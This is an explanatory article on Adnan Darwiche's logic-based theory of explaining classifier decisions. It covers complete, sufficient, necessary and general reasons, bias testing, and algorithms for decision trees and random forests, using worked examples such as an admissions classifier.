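# Adnan Darwiche's work on necessary and sufficient explanations of classifiers

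## Background: classifiers as formulas and the complete reason for a decision

Explainable artificial intelligence is the study of why a machine-learning system produced a particular output. Much of it concerns classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as loan applications into "approve" or "decline". Since 2018, Adnan Darwiche, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, has worked with students and colleagues on a theory that uses logic to derive the reasons for a classifier's decision from an exact description of the classifier's behaviour.

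*Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023), a tutorial on the theory, addresses three questions. What is the reason for a decision on a given input? Which minimal aspects of the input guarantee the decision? Which minimal changes to the input would lead to a different decision? The answer to the first question is a logical formula called the complete reason, from which Darwiche derives the answers to the other two.

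### Classifiers as class formulas

An instance is one input to a classifier, with a value for every feature. A naive Bayes classifier computes a probability, a random forest takes a vote among decision trees, and a neural network performs a long chain of arithmetic, but each is a function from instances to classes. When every feature has finitely many values, there are finitely many instances, so for each class there is a logical formula, called the class formula, that is true of exactly the instances in that class.

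*A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) uses an example to show how a classifier that computes with probabilities can be reduced to a formula without them. A naive Bayes classifier decides university admissions based on four yes/no features, which are work experience (w), being a first-time applicant (f), passing the entrance exam (e) and good grades (g). It starts from a 0.30 probability of admission, updates it with each feature, and admits anyone who ends at 0.50 or above. Take an applicant who has work experience, has applied before, failed the exam and has good grades. The starting odds are 0.3 to 0.7, or about 0.43. Using the paper's error rates for the features, the applicant's four values give multipliers of 9.6, 0.375, 0.71 and 8.8. These raise the odds to about 9.6 to 1 and the probability to 0.906, so the classifier admits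 the applicant.

The same calculation for all sixteen possible applicants yields six admissions, and those six are exactly the applicants who satisfy

(w and g) or (w and f and e) or (f and e and g).

This formula contains no probabilities, yet it agrees with the classifier on every applicant. However, it does not record how far a score is from the decision threshold. It treats an applicant with every qualification except good grades, who scores 0.564, the same as an applicant with all four, who scores 0.997. Reasons drawn from a class formula therefore explain the decision but not the classifier's confidence in it.

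A numeric feature such as age has infinitely many values, but a decision tree only compares it with a few thresholds, so its values can be grouped into a finite number of intervals. Darwiche's tutorial uses a tree that divides age into three intervals (under 18, 18 to 40, 40 and over) and body mass index (BMI) into four (with cuts at 25, 27 and 30). Patients in the same age and BMI intervals always get the same decision, so twelve combinations cover everyone. The class formula for "yes" is then short: under 18 with a BMI of at least 30, or 18 to 40 with at least 27, or 40 and over with at least 25.

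A classifier with several classes has one formula for each class, and an instance normally satisfies exactly one of them. Ji and Darwiche (2026), in *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, note that an instance can belong to more than one class when the trees of a random forest tie. Because writing class formulas by listing instances is impractical for large classifiers, Darwiche's group compiles a learned classifier into a formula or circuit that makes the same decisions. The theory can then be applied to the formula or circuit without using the original classifier.

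### Implicants and implicates

The theory rests on two notions from classical logic, which a small formula is enough to introduce. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, use a classifier that admits an applicant exactly when

e and (not-f or g or w)

is true: the applicant must pass the exam and must also have applied before, have good grades or have work experience.

An implicant is an "and" of conditions that guarantees the formula is true. For example, "e and not-f and g" is an implicant here, but g is unnecessary because "e and not-f" already guarantees admission. A prime implicant is an implicant from which no condition can be removed without losing the guarantee. The implicant "e and not-f" is prime because neither e nor not-f guarantees admission alone. The formula has two other prime implicants, "e and g" and "e and w".

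An implicate runs in the other direction. It is an "or" of conditions that must hold whenever the formula is true. Every admitted applicant satisfies "e or g", so that is an implicate. But every admitted applicant satisfies e by itself, so "e or g" is not prime. The prime implicates are the single condition e and the clause "not-f or g or w". (A clause is an "or" of conditions.)

Prime implicants belong to the classifier as a whole, but an explanation must also concern the instance. *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) calls the first a global property and the second a local one. Darwiche and Hirth's applicant Greg passed the exam, has applied before, has poor grades and has work experience. "e and g" (passing the exam and having good grades) is a prime implicant of the formula that admits Greg, but it does not explain his admission because his grades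 are poor.

### From PI-explanations to the complete reason

In 2018, Shih and colleagues extended this connection to instances by defining a PI-explanation (PI for prime implicant) as a minimal set of the instance's own feature values that guarantees the decision, whatever values the other features take. In their four-feature example, a rejected applicant has work experience and is applying for the first time, but failed the exam and has poor grades. The only PI-explanation for the rejection is not-e and not-g, the failed exam and the poor grades.

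Explanations of larger classifiers are less tidy. Shih and colleagues trained a naive Bayes classifier to predict the party of members of the US House of Representatives from sixteen key votes. They found 30 PI-explanations for its correct classification of one Republican, the shortest of which fixed nine votes. Thirty overlapping lists of votes explain a decision poorly, and in the worst case the number of PI-explanations grows exponentially.

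The 2018 algorithm could also miss some prime implicants, because it computed only a cover, a set of prime implicants that together are equivalent to the formula. Darwiche and Hirth give the example "(x and z) or (y and not-z)". The prime implicant "x and y" is not needed to state this formula, so an algorithm may skip it. But "x and y" is a valid explanation for an instance with x, y and z, and any check that has to examine every explanation can go wrong without it.

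To solve this problem, they studied a single formula instead of the list. They renamed PI-explanations sufficient reasons and defined the complete reason as the "or" of all of them. Greg has two sufficient reasons, "e and not-f" and "e and w", so the complete reason for admitting Greg is "e and (not-f or w)". Another applicant, Susan, passed the exam and has good grades, but is applying for the first time and has no work experience. The same classifier admits Susan too, but for a different reason, since Susan does not satisfy Greg's complete reason.

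The extended journal version, *On the (Complete) Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2022), describes the complete reason as a necessary and sufficient condition for explaining a decision. Weakening it while still guaranteeing the decision would admit properties that the instance does not have, and strengthening it would leave out some property of the instance that could have triggered the decision. The formula can be small even when there are exponentially many sufficient reasons, and Darwiche and Hirth compute it in linear time for suitable circuits.

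A footnote in the 2020 paper credits Pierre Marquis, a logician at the Université d'Artois, with noticing that an existing logical operation, literal forgetting, could express the complete reason. In *On Quantifying Literals in Boolean Logic and Its Applications to Explainable AI*, Darwiche and Marquis (2021) developed the dual of that operation, universal literal quantification, and used it to restate the complete reason. They worked mainly with yes/no features and only sketched the extension to features with more values. In *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, Darwiche and Ji (2022) built on that sketch, applied it to decision trees and decision graphs with many classes, and interpreted the prime implicates of the complete reason as necessary reasons.

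### The definition and the quantification operator

The complete reason is the weakest, or most general, formula that guarantees the decision and is built with "and" and "or" from the instance's own feature values. Darwiche explains in the tutorial that without the restriction to the instance's own values, the weakest condition that guarantees the class would be the class formula itself, so every instance in the class would receive the same explanation.

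The operator turns this description into a calculation. Let D be a class formula and X a feature with values x_1 to x_n. Write "D given x_j" for the formula that results from fixing X at x_j inside D. Quantifying the value x_i from D gives

(D given x_i) and, for every other value x_j, (x_i or (D given x_j)).

If an instance has the value x_i, every part after the first is true, so the instance satisfies the result as long as it satisfies D. If it has some other value, it must satisfy all the parts, which means D must hold whatever the value of X. The operator therefore removes exactly those members of the class that belong to it because their value of X is not x_i. Darwiche and Marquis call this selection. Applying the operator to every value in the instance, in any order, produces the complete reason.

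For example, suppose a feature X has three values, x_1, x_2 and x_3. The class formula requires only that X is not x_1, and the instance has x_2. The formula is true when X is fixed at x_2 or x_3 and false when X is fixed at x_1, so the operator gives "true and (x_2 or false) and (x_2 or true)", which simplifies to x_2. The complete reason therefore requires x_2, even though the class formula also allows x_3, because a complete reason can contain only the instance's own values.

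The complete reason can be too strict. For a patient of 42 with a BMI of 28, the complete reason in the age-and-BMI tree is "40 or over, and BMI between 27 and 30", which only repeats the instance. The later work therefore adds a weaker notion, the general reason, which may restrict a feature to a set of values instead of a single one. The two reasons are the same when all features are yes/no.

### Luna's admission

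Darwiche and Ji illustrate the complete reason with an admissions classifier that has the four features above and a fifth, coming from a rich hometown (r). It is a separate classifier from the earlier ones, and it admits an applicant who satisfies all five clauses of

(e or g)(e or r)(e or w)(f or r)(not-f or g or w),

where neighbouring brackets are joined by "and". Luna passed the exam, has applied before, has good grades, comes from a rich hometown and has work experience: e, not-f, g, r, w. Each clause contains at least one of these values, so the classifier admits Luna.

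Darwiche and Marquis prove that when the features are yes/no and the formula is made of clauses, a value can be quantified simply by deleting its opposite from every clause. The opposites of Luna's values are not-e, f, not-g, not-r and not-w, and only one of them occurs in the formula.

| Clause | Opposite of one of Luna's values | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| e or g | none | e or g |
| e or r | none | e or r |
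| e or w | none | e or w |
| f or r | f | r |
| not-f or g or w | none | not-f or g or w |

The fourth clause shrinks to r. Since r now has to hold, "e or r" holds automatically and can go. The complete reason is

(e or g)(e or w)(r)(not-f or g or w).

The last clause keeps not-f because not-f is one of Luna's own values.

The full operator gives the same result as the shortcut. Setting f to false satisfies the last clause and reduces "f or r" to r, which leaves (e or g)(e or w)(r). Setting f to true satisfies "f or r" and reduces the last clause to "g or w", which leaves (e or g)(e or r)(e or w)(g or w). The operator adds "not-f or" to each clause of the second result and conjoins these clauses with the first result. Only "not-f or g or w" adds a new condition, because the other added clauses follow from (e or g)(e or w)(r). Quantifying e, g, r and w doesn't change the formula further.

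The classifier admits twelve of the 32 possible applicants, and nine of the twelve satisfy Luna's complete reason. One of the other three is April, an applicant in Darwiche and Hirth's case study of the same classifier, who passed the exam, has good grades and work experience, and is a first-time applicant from a hometown that is not rich. Luna and April share the values e, g and w, but these are not enough for admission, because the classifier rejects an applicant who has them but has applied before and is not from a rich hometown. April is admitted because she is also a first-time applicant, and Luna because she also comes from a rich hometown. Darwiche and Ji call each prime implicant of Luna's complete reason a sufficient reason for admitting her, and each prime implicate a necessary reason.

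### Why the hometown counts as bias

Darwiche and Hirth call a decision biased if changing only protected features could change it. Protected features are those that should play no part in the decision, such as gender or ethnicity, and someone has to designate them in advance. If coming from a rich hometown (r) is protected, the decision on Luna is biased, because the classifier would reject the same application with only r changed to not-r. Luna's exam result, grades and experience would be the same, but the clause "f or r" would fail because Luna is not a first-time applicant either.

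The complete reason is enough to determine whether a decision is biased, without searching through altered applications. The test is to replace every value of an unprotected feature in the complete reason with "true"; the decision is biased unless the result is true of everyone. In Luna's case, r remains, so the decision is biased. Robin, another applicant in the case study, differs from Luna only in applying for the first time. Robin's complete reason is (e or g)(e or r)(e or w)(f or r)(g or w), and the replacement makes every clause true. Robin would get in from any hometown, so this decision is unbiased even though r appears in the formula. But the presence of r means that Robin's admission can depend on it if other parts of the application change. The classifier must therefore make a biased decision on somebody, which makes the classifier itself biased.

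Darwiche and Marquis use quantification to find all such cases at once. Six of the twelve admitted applicants would lose their place if they did not come from a rich hometown. Two of the six failed the entrance exam, and both have good grades and work experience. However, the test's result depends on which features are listed as protected. Because the test holds every other feature fixed, it would pass a classifier that favoured rich hometowns indirectly, through an unprotected feature such as the school an applicant attended.

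## What the theorems say about sufficient and necessary reasons

Luna's complete reason, (e or g)(e or w)(r)(not-f or g or w), is enough to work out which of her values guarantee her admission and which changes would get her rejected.

### Luna's two lists

The complete reason is the weakest condition built from Luna's own values that guarantees admission. Any set of her values that guarantees admission, read as an "and" of those values, is also such a condition, so it implies the complete reason. Conversely, any set that implies the complete reason guarantees admission. The sufficient reasons are the minimal sets that guarantee admission, so they are exactly the prime implicants of the complete reason.

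Multiplying out the brackets produces them. "(e or g)(e or w)" is the same as "e or (g and w)". Combining this with the last clause gives four options: e with not-f, e with g, e with w, or g with w. Each of them also needs r. The prime implicates take no work, because the complete reason is already an "and" of clauses, it uses only one value of each feature, and none of its clauses contains another. The four clauses are the four necessary reasons. (The rows of the table are not pairs.)

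| Sufficient reasons | Necessary reasons |
|---|---|
| e, g, r | r |
| e, r, w | e, g |
| e, not-f, r | e, w |
| g, r, w | not-f, g, w |

The third sufficient reason means that the classifier admits anyone who passed the exam, has applied before and comes from a rich hometown, whatever their grades and work experience.

Violating a necessary reason means changing every value in it. If Luna had failed the exam and had poor grades, the clause "e or g" would be false and the classifier would reject her. Either change alone would leave her admitted, because she would still have g, r and w if she had failed the exam, or e, r and w if she had poor grades.

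### How each list determines the other

If someone changes a set of Luna's values that shares nothing with one of her sufficient reasons, that reason still holds and she is still admitted. A set that can flip the decision must therefore contain a value from every sufficient reason. Conversely, if a set contains a value from every sufficient reason, the values outside it don't include any complete sufficient reason. Those values don't guarantee admission, so some change within the set will flip the decision. The necessary reasons are therefore the minimal sets that contain a value from every sufficient reason, which are called minimal hitting sets.

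Luna's lists confirm this. The value r occurs in all four sufficient reasons, so {r} meets them all. A set that contains e but not r meets three of them and must also contain g or w to meet the fourth, which gives {e, g} and {e, w}. A set with neither r nor e must contain g to meet the first sufficient reason, w to meet the second and not-f to meet the third, and {not-f, g, w} also meets the fourth.

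The sufficient reasons can also be derived from the necessary ones. A set that shares a value with every necessary reason must contain r. If it contains e, it needs one more value from {not-f, g, w}. If it doesn't contain e, it needs both g and w. These choices give the same four sufficient reasons.

Alexey Ignatiev and colleagues established this duality in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020), using the terms abductive and contrastive explanation. They start from the fact that an instance's values contradict the claim that the classifier decided otherwise. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of those values that still contradicts the claim, and a contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose removal ends the contradiction. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) infers from the duality that a feature occurs in some abductive explanation exactly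 when it occurs in some contrastive one. A feature that appears in no sufficient reason is therefore never part of a minimal change that flips the decision.

### Congruent decisions

Darwiche and Ji call two instances congruent if the values they share are enough to guarantee the class. Instances of the same class need not be congruent. Luna and April, for example, are both admitted, but for different reasons. Darwiche and Ji prove that the instances congruent to a given instance are exactly those that satisfy its complete reason.

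Eight of the other eleven admitted applicants are therefore congruent to Luna. The remaining three, including April, are all first-time applicants from hometowns that are not rich.

Congruence is not transitive. Luna and Robin share the values e, g, r and w, which guarantee admission, and Robin and April share e, f, g and w, which also guarantee it, but Luna and April are not congruent. Admitted applicants therefore don't fall into separate groups that each have one reason, and a complete reason has to be worked out from a particular instance.

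### Necessary reasons as contrastive explanations

Congruence is also the main tool in Darwiche and Ji's proof that necessary reasons and contrastive explanations are the same. Darwiche and Ji restate Ignatiev and colleagues' definition without notation, describing a contrastive explanation as a minimal set N of the instance's values such that the remaining values do not guarantee the decision. They prove that the remaining values fail to guarantee the decision exactly when the complete reason implies the "or" of the values in N.

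Suppose first that the complete reason implies this "or". Take a second instance that differs from the original on every feature in N and agrees with it everywhere else. This instance makes the "or" false, so it does not satisfy the complete reason and is not congruent to the original. The two instances share only the values outside N, so those values do not guarantee the decision.

If the complete reason does not imply the "or", then some instance satisfies the complete reason without having any value in N. This instance is congruent to the original, so the values they share, all of which lie outside N, guarantee the decision. The minimal sets on the two sides are therefore the same, so the contrastive explanations are the prime implicates of the complete reason.

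The proof also shows that at least one way of changing all the values in a necessary reason flips the decision, and that changing only some of them never does. If the features are yes/no, there is only one way to change them all, so that change always flips the decision. If a feature has more than two values, some ways of changing them all may not flip it. In *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers*, Zhang and Darwiche (2026) say only that an instance that violates a necessary reason "is not guaranteed to belong to the same class".

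Darwiche and Ji give the example of a college applicant with an SAT score below 1450, a medium grade average, a failed essay and a failed interview. The classifier rejects the applicant, and one of the three necessary reasons is {medium grade average, failed essay}. If the applicant had a high average and a passed essay, the classifier would admit them. If they had a low average and a passed essay, it would still reject them, but for a different reason. The two rejected applications share only the SAT score and the failed interview, which do not justify a rejection by themselves.

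### Aiming for a particular class

When a classifier has more than two classes, changing a decision may not lead to the desired one. Darwiche considers a lender that approves a large loan, approves a small loan or declines. An applicant approved for a small loan who violates a necessary reason may end up approved for a large loan or declined.

The remedy is to ask why the applicant did not get a large loan. Merging "small loan" and "declined" into one class leaves a classifier with two classes, so any change that takes the applicant out of the merged class produces a large loan. The necessary reasons for the merged decision are called targeted contrastive explanations. Ignatiev and colleagues had discussed such explanations, and *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) notes that the basic definition is simple to adapt to a target class. Darwiche and Ji added a way to get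 these explanations from a complete reason.

They illustrate it with a small tree that has two yes/no features, X and Y, and three classes. An instance with values x_2 and y_1 falls in class 2, and its necessary reasons are {x_2} and {y_1}. Changing X moves the instance to class 1, and changing Y moves it to class 3. For the question "why not class 3?", the only necessary reason is {y_1}.

Merging requires every instance to have exactly one class. Ties in a random forest can violate this requirement, and being in another class then no longer rules out being in the target class. Ji and Darwiche therefore had to extend the method in their 2026 work on random forests.

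Counterfactual explanations are closely related to necessary reasons. Darwiche and Ji use a definition by Audemard, Koriche and Marquis, in which a counterfactual explanation is an instance of another class that differs from the original on as few features as possible. With yes/no features, these instances correspond one to one to the shortest necessary reasons. Luna's only counterfactual explanation in this sense is the same application from a hometown that is not rich, since {r} is her only necessary reason of length one. Changing both features in {e, g} would also change the decision, and changing either alone would not, but {e, g} is not one of the shortest necessary reasons. When features have more than two values, the correspondence is looser, because a counterfactual explanation includes the new values and a necessary reason does not. The term also has broader meanings in the literature,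 some of which cover every necessary reason.

### General reasons and the patient Susan

In *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features*, Ji and Darwiche (2023) set out to supply the missing new values. Their example is a decision tree that uses age, weight and blood type to classify patients as susceptible to a disease or not. It classifies Susan, who is 55 or over, is overweight and has blood type A, as susceptible. For patients of 55 or over, the tree works as follows.

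| Weight | Type A | Type B | Type AB | Type O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Under | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Normal | yes | yes | no | no |

Susan's complete reason is "55 or over, and (type A or overweight)". Her sufficient reasons are {55 or over, type A} and {55 or over, overweight}, and her necessary reasons are {55 or over} and {overweight, type A}. There are six ways to violate the second necessary reason, since her weight could be under or normal and her blood type could be B, AB or O. According to the table, three of the six flip the decision.

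The general reason relaxes one restriction in the definition of the complete reason. Its building blocks need not be the instance's own values; they can be any conditions on single features that the instance meets, such as "type A or B". It is the weakest formula made from such blocks with "and" and "or" that still guarantees the decision. Its operator is simpler than the earlier one. For a class formula D and an instance with the value x_i, the result is

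(D given x_i) and D.

Applying this to every value in the instance keeps only the members of the class that stay in it when any of their features change to match the instance. The complete reason is stricter, because a member must stay in the class when the features on which it differs from the instance change to any value. The complete reason therefore implies the general reason, which implies the class formula.

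From the general reason, Ji and Darwiche obtain two new kinds of explanation. Susan's general sufficient reasons are

- 55 or over, and type A or B;
- 55 or over, and overweight.

The first contains more information than its simple counterpart, since it shows that type B would have served as well as type A. Her general necessary reasons are

- 55 or over;
- overweight, or type A, B or AB;
- overweight or underweight, or type A or B.

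Every violation of a general necessary reason flips the decision, as long as the other features stay as they are. To violate the second reason, Susan must have type O and be underweight or of normal weight. To violate the third, she must be of normal weight and have type AB or O. The decision is no in all of these cases, which together are exactly the three successful changes out of the six.

Ji and Darwiche also compare the tree with a variant that gives Susan the same decision, with the same sufficient and necessary reasons but different general reasons. In the variant, one general sufficient reason is "55 or over, and type A or O", and the general necessary reasons are "55 or over" and "type A or O, or normal weight or overweight". A change to normal weight and type AB flips the decision in the first tree but not in the variant. Two classifiers can therefore share the same simple reasons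 for a decision but differ in which changes would reverse it, which matters to someone who wants another outcome.

### Why the features must be minimal

General reasons need a condition that simple ones do not. With yes/no features, the only way to weaken an "and" of conditions is to drop one of them. With more values, a condition can also become weaker by allowing more values, so a prime implicant may mention features that it doesn't need. Susan's general reason has a third prime implicant:

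55 or over, and overweight or underweight, and type A, B or AB.

It guarantees the decision, and no part of it can be relaxed. But it picks out all three of Susan's values, although her age and weight are enough by themselves. Ji and Darwiche therefore accept a prime implicant or prime implicate only if no other one uses a strict subset of its features. They call this condition variable-minimality. With it, the instance's own values in the general sufficient reasons are exactly the simple sufficient reasons, and the same holds for necessary reasons. An earlier proposal for general explanations lacked the condition and so did not have this property.

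However, the general sufficient reasons can lose some of the information in the general reason. An underweight patient of 60 with type AB satisfies Susan's general reason but neither of her general sufficient reasons. This cannot happen with simple reasons, because the "or" of the sufficient reasons and the "and" of the necessary reasons are both equivalent to the complete reason.

*Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) also extends explanations to sets of values, but differs in its contrastive explanations, where the sets apply to the features that stay fixed. An explanation therefore still does not specify which new values the other features should take, but the underlying sets of features and the duality between them remain the same as before.

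### Numeric features

For the patient of 42 with a BMI of 28, the complete reason only repeated the instance. The general reason starts from the class formula: under 18 with a BMI of at least 30, or 18 to 40 with at least 27, or 40 and over with at least 25. Fixing the age at 40 or over turns this formula into "BMI of at least 25". Everyone in the class already meets that condition, so adding it removes nobody. Fixing the BMI between 27 and 30 turns the formula into "18 or over", which removes the patients under 18. What remains is

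(18 or over, and BMI of at least 27) or (40 or over, and BMI of at least 25).

The two halves are the general sufficient reasons. The first shows that the decision would have been the same for a 20-year-old with this patient's BMI. A reason limited to this patient's own intervals cannot express that.

The simple necessary reasons, {40 or over} and {BMI between 27 and 30}, are poor guides to what would change the decision. An age of 30 violates the first and a BMI of 35 violates the second, but neither changes the decision. The general necessary reasons are "18 or over" and "BMI of at least 25", whose thresholds are where changing one feature alone starts to affect the decision.

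Variable-minimality has a drawback here too. The general reason has a third prime implicate, "40 or over, or BMI of at least 27". Changing the age to 30 and the BMI to 26 violates it and flips the decision, although neither change would do so alone. The definition discards this prime implicate because others use age alone or BMI alone. General necessary reasons are reliable, but they therefore do not list every combination of new values that flips the decision without a superfluous change.

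### Other meanings of "necessary reason"

Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, object to necessary reasons that guarantee only that some change to the features will flip the decision, and call them "of no use to a human user". That is too harsh, since such a reason still identifies which features have to change together, but they are right that it doesn't give the new values. Their alternative, the sceptical necessary reason, is a set of the instance's values such that every way of changing all of them flips the decision, though such a set may not exist.

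Their example is a classifier that chooses an outing from the temperature and a friend's favourite activity. On a freezing day with a friend who likes reading, it picks the cinema. It would still pick the cinema if the weather were mild, if the friend liked climbing, or if the weather were mild and the friend liked skiing, so no set of values passes the sceptical test. Under Ji and Darwiche's definition, however, the general necessary reasons are "freezing or mild" and "reading or climbing". Hot weather violates the first and leads to the beach, and a friend who likes skiing violates the second and leads to the mountains. A general necessary reason exists whenever some change can flip the decision. Amgoud and Cooper discuss three notable earlier works on necessary reasons, but not Ji and Darwiche's.

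Other papers use the term for a property of a whole class. *On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification* (Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro, 2025) defines a global necessary reason as a condition that every instance of a class satisfies. Amgoud and Cooper abbreviate a similar notion to GNR, which Ji and Darwiche use for general necessary reasons. The twelve applicants whom Luna's classifier admits have no feature value in common, so admission has no global necessary reason in Amgoud and Cooper's sense, but Luna's own admission has four necessary reasons in Darwiche's sense.

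Darwiche's own usage has also shifted. In 2020, Darwiche and Hirth used "necessary reason" for the values that all the sufficient reasons share, which in Luna's case is r alone. "Sufficient reason" also has more than one meaning. Darwiche uses it for values that guarantee the present decision, while Amgoud and Cooper use it for values whose presence would lead to a different one.

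## Algorithms, complexity and measured running times

Luna's reasons are easy to work out by hand because her classifier is a formula of five clauses. For a learned classifier, a program has to compute the class formula, then the complete reason for the decision, and then the sufficient or necessary reasons. The first two steps take little computation for decision trees. For random forests and Bayesian networks, just getting a class formula in a suitable form can take an hour or more.

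### Reading a complete reason off a tree

A decision graph is a decision tree in which a node may have several parents. Darwiche and Ji found a closed form that gives the complete reason for any decision of a tree or graph, in time proportional to its size. It works upwards from the leaves:

- A leaf with the instance's class becomes "true", and a leaf with any other class becomes "false".
- A node that tests a feature becomes an "and" with one part for each branch. For the branch that the instance follows, the part is simply the formula of the node below. For any other branch, it is that formula "or" the instance's value of the feature.

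The second rule covers the two cases in which a branch that the instance does not follow cannot change the class. Either the instance keeps the value that leads it away from the branch, or its other values guarantee the same class further down the branch.

In a hypothetical example, the patient is 42 with a BMI of 28, and the tree tests age first and then compares BMI with one threshold.

| Age branch | BMI needed for "yes" | Formula of the node below | Part of the "and" |
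|---|---|---|---|
| under 18 | at least 30 | false | 40 or over |
| 18 to 40 | at least 27 | BMI between 27 and 30 | 40 or over, or BMI between 27 and 30 |
| 40 and over | at least 25 | BMI between 27 and 30 | BMI between 27 and 30 |

The middle part follows from the other two, so the complete reason is "40 or over, and BMI between 27 and 30", as before.

Trees often test a numeric feature several times on the same path. Darwiche and Ji give the example of a tree that classifies irises and compares petal width with 0.6, then 1.7, then 1.5. They divide the widths into four intervals and require each later test to split only the intervals that are still possible. If the instance's value is no longer possible at a node, the closed form doesn't add that value again.

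The resulting formula is therefore or-decomposable, meaning it has no negated parts and the branches of every "or" share no features. It also contains only one value of each feature, so algorithms can treat it like a formula with yes/no features.

### Shortest necessary reasons

A complete reason can have too many prime implicants and prime implicates for a person to read, so Darwiche and Ji look for the shortest ones. Their algorithm for necessary reasons first gives each part of the formula a length, which is the smallest number of values that have to change to make that part false. A single value has length 1. The length of an "or" is the sum of its branches' lengths, because every branch has to become false. The length of an "and" is the smallest of its branches' lengths, because one false branch is enough.

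In Luna's complete reason, (e or g)(e or w)(r)(not-f or g or w), the four parts have lengths 2, 2, 1 and 3, so the formula has length 1, the minimum. The algorithm removes the branches of each "and" that are longer than the minimum. Only r remains, so {r} is Luna's only shortest necessary reason. Robin's complete reason, (e or g)(e or r)(e or w)(f or r)(g or w), has five parts of length 2, so the algorithm removes none and returns five necessary reasons.

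Adding lengths would give wrong answers if the branches of an "or" shared features, but an or-decomposable formula cannot contain such an "or". For example, in "(e and g) or (e and w)", each branch has length 1 and the sum is 2, but changing e alone makes the formula false.

The algorithm also avoids a slow step of the standard method, which checks whether any of the reasons it has found contains another. After the pruning, all the reasons that meet at an "and" have the same length, so none can contain another. The algorithm runs in O(M·E) time, where M is the number of shortest necessary reasons and E is the number of edges in the circuit.

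For a decision tree, M is never very large. Darwiche and Ji prove that a decision has at most as many necessary reasons as the tree has leaves of other classes. Each of these leaves contributes at most one clause, which consists of the instance's values that keep it from reaching that leaf. The age-and-BMI tree above has three "no" leaves, and the decision for the patient has two necessary reasons.

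### Why sufficient reasons are harder

A single sufficient reason is easy to find in a decision tree. *On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits* (De Colnet and Marquis, 2023) describes a greedy method that starts with all the instance's values and drops them one by one, as long as the rest still guarantee the decision. The result depends on the order in which values are dropped. Dropping e and then not-f leaves Luna with {g, r, w}, while dropping g and then not-f leaves {e, r, w}.

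Finding a shortest sufficient reason is much harder. In 2020, Barceló and colleagues proved that checking whether a decision has a sufficient reason of at most k values is NP-complete, even for a decision tree. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time.

Listing all the sufficient reasons is difficult too, partly because a tree's decision can have exponentially many of them, as Audemard and colleagues showed in 2021. Since writing out a long list takes a long time, a fairer standard is time polynomial in the combined size of the tree and the list. De Colnet and Marquis prove that an algorithm meeting this standard would also settle the long-standing question of whether the minimal hitting sets of any collection of sets can be listed that efficiently. The two problems are connected because a tree's necessary reasons can be computed quickly, and the sufficient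 reasons are their minimal hitting sets.

Listing all the prime implicants of the class formula is easier than listing only those that apply to one instance. De Colnet and Marquis give an efficient algorithm for the whole formula, which works for decision trees and for some more compact circuits. A part of the tree never has more prime implicants than the whole tree, so building the list from the parts wastes little work. But a part can have more sufficient reasons for an instance than the whole tree, so a program may spend its time on reasons that don't appear in the final list.

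Darwiche and Ji therefore offer an algorithm for shortest sufficient reasons that has no polynomial guarantee but keeps the search small. It looks for sets of at most k values that guarantee the decision, starting with k = 0 and raising k by one until it finds some. Once it has chosen values for one part of an "and", it uses them to simplify the other parts and allows those parts only as many values as remain within the limit of k.

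For Luna, the algorithm fails immediately with k = 0. With k = 1, choosing e satisfies both "e or g" and "e or w" but leaves out r, and choosing g doesn't satisfy "e or w". With k = 2, the algorithm can choose e and r, but the last clause still needs not-f, g or w. If it chooses g and then e or w, it can't also choose r. With k = 3, it succeeds and stops. All four of Luna's sufficient reasons have three values, so in her case the shortest ones are the complete list.

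### The 2022 benchmark

Darwiche and Ji tested their algorithms on ten decision trees learned from public datasets and five decision graphs compiled from Bayesian networks. They used 13,963 instances, with a limit of 60 seconds per instance. The algorithm for shortest sufficient reasons timed out on 37 instances, and the standard method for listing all sufficient reasons timed out on 2,222.

Much of the gap in running time arises because one algorithm lists all sufficient reasons and the other lists only the shortest. On the gisette benchmark, decisions had an average of about 3,288 sufficient reasons and about 96 shortest ones. Listing all of them took 6.2 seconds on average, compared with 0.05 seconds for the shortest. These averages understate the difference because they exclude instances that either method failed to finish, including 486 on which the full listing timed out. On a decision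 graph called mooring, however, finding the shortest reasons took longer, with an average of 4.0 seconds compared with 2.4 for all sufficient reasons.

Necessary reasons were much easier to compute. The algorithm for the shortest ones never timed out, and it averaged 0.03 seconds on a decision graph with 3.7 million nodes. Even the standard method for listing all necessary reasons timed out on only 19 instances, all from decision graphs, to which the bound on leaves does not apply. Real instances might have taken longer on the decision graphs. Darwiche and Ji had no real data for these classifiers, so they used random instances, which they had found much easier than real ones on the trees.

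### Compiling random forests

The closed form does not apply directly to a random forest, whose decision depends on a vote among many trees. Ji and Darwiche (2026) count the votes with a sorting network, a fixed arrangement of comparators that each take two inputs and output the larger and the smaller. For true/false inputs, the larger is their "or" and the smaller is their "and". The network's inputs are formulas, one per tree, each true when its tree votes for a given class. The network moves the true ones to the front, so its fourth output is true exactly when at least four trees vote for the class. With eight trees and two classes, that output is the class formula.

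With more than two classes, whether a class wins also depends on how the remaining votes are split. Four votes out of ten win if the other two classes have three each, but lose if one of them has five. Ji and Darwiche therefore compare classes in pairs. Class A has at least as many votes as class B when the number of trees that vote for A plus the number that do not vote for B is at least the total number of trees. With ten trees, four votes against three give 4 + 7 = 11, which is enough, but four against five give only 4 + 5 = 9. The class formula for A is the "and" of its comparisons with all the other classes.

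In their main comparison, Ji and Darwiche built these circuits on 19 datasets, for forests of 15 to 100 trees with a maximum tree depth of 4. The slowest case took 7.11 seconds for all classes together. An earlier method that compiles forests into decision diagrams took 3,297 seconds on the same dataset, although they copied that time from another paper instead of rerunning the method. With 1,000 trees, their slowest case took 324 seconds.

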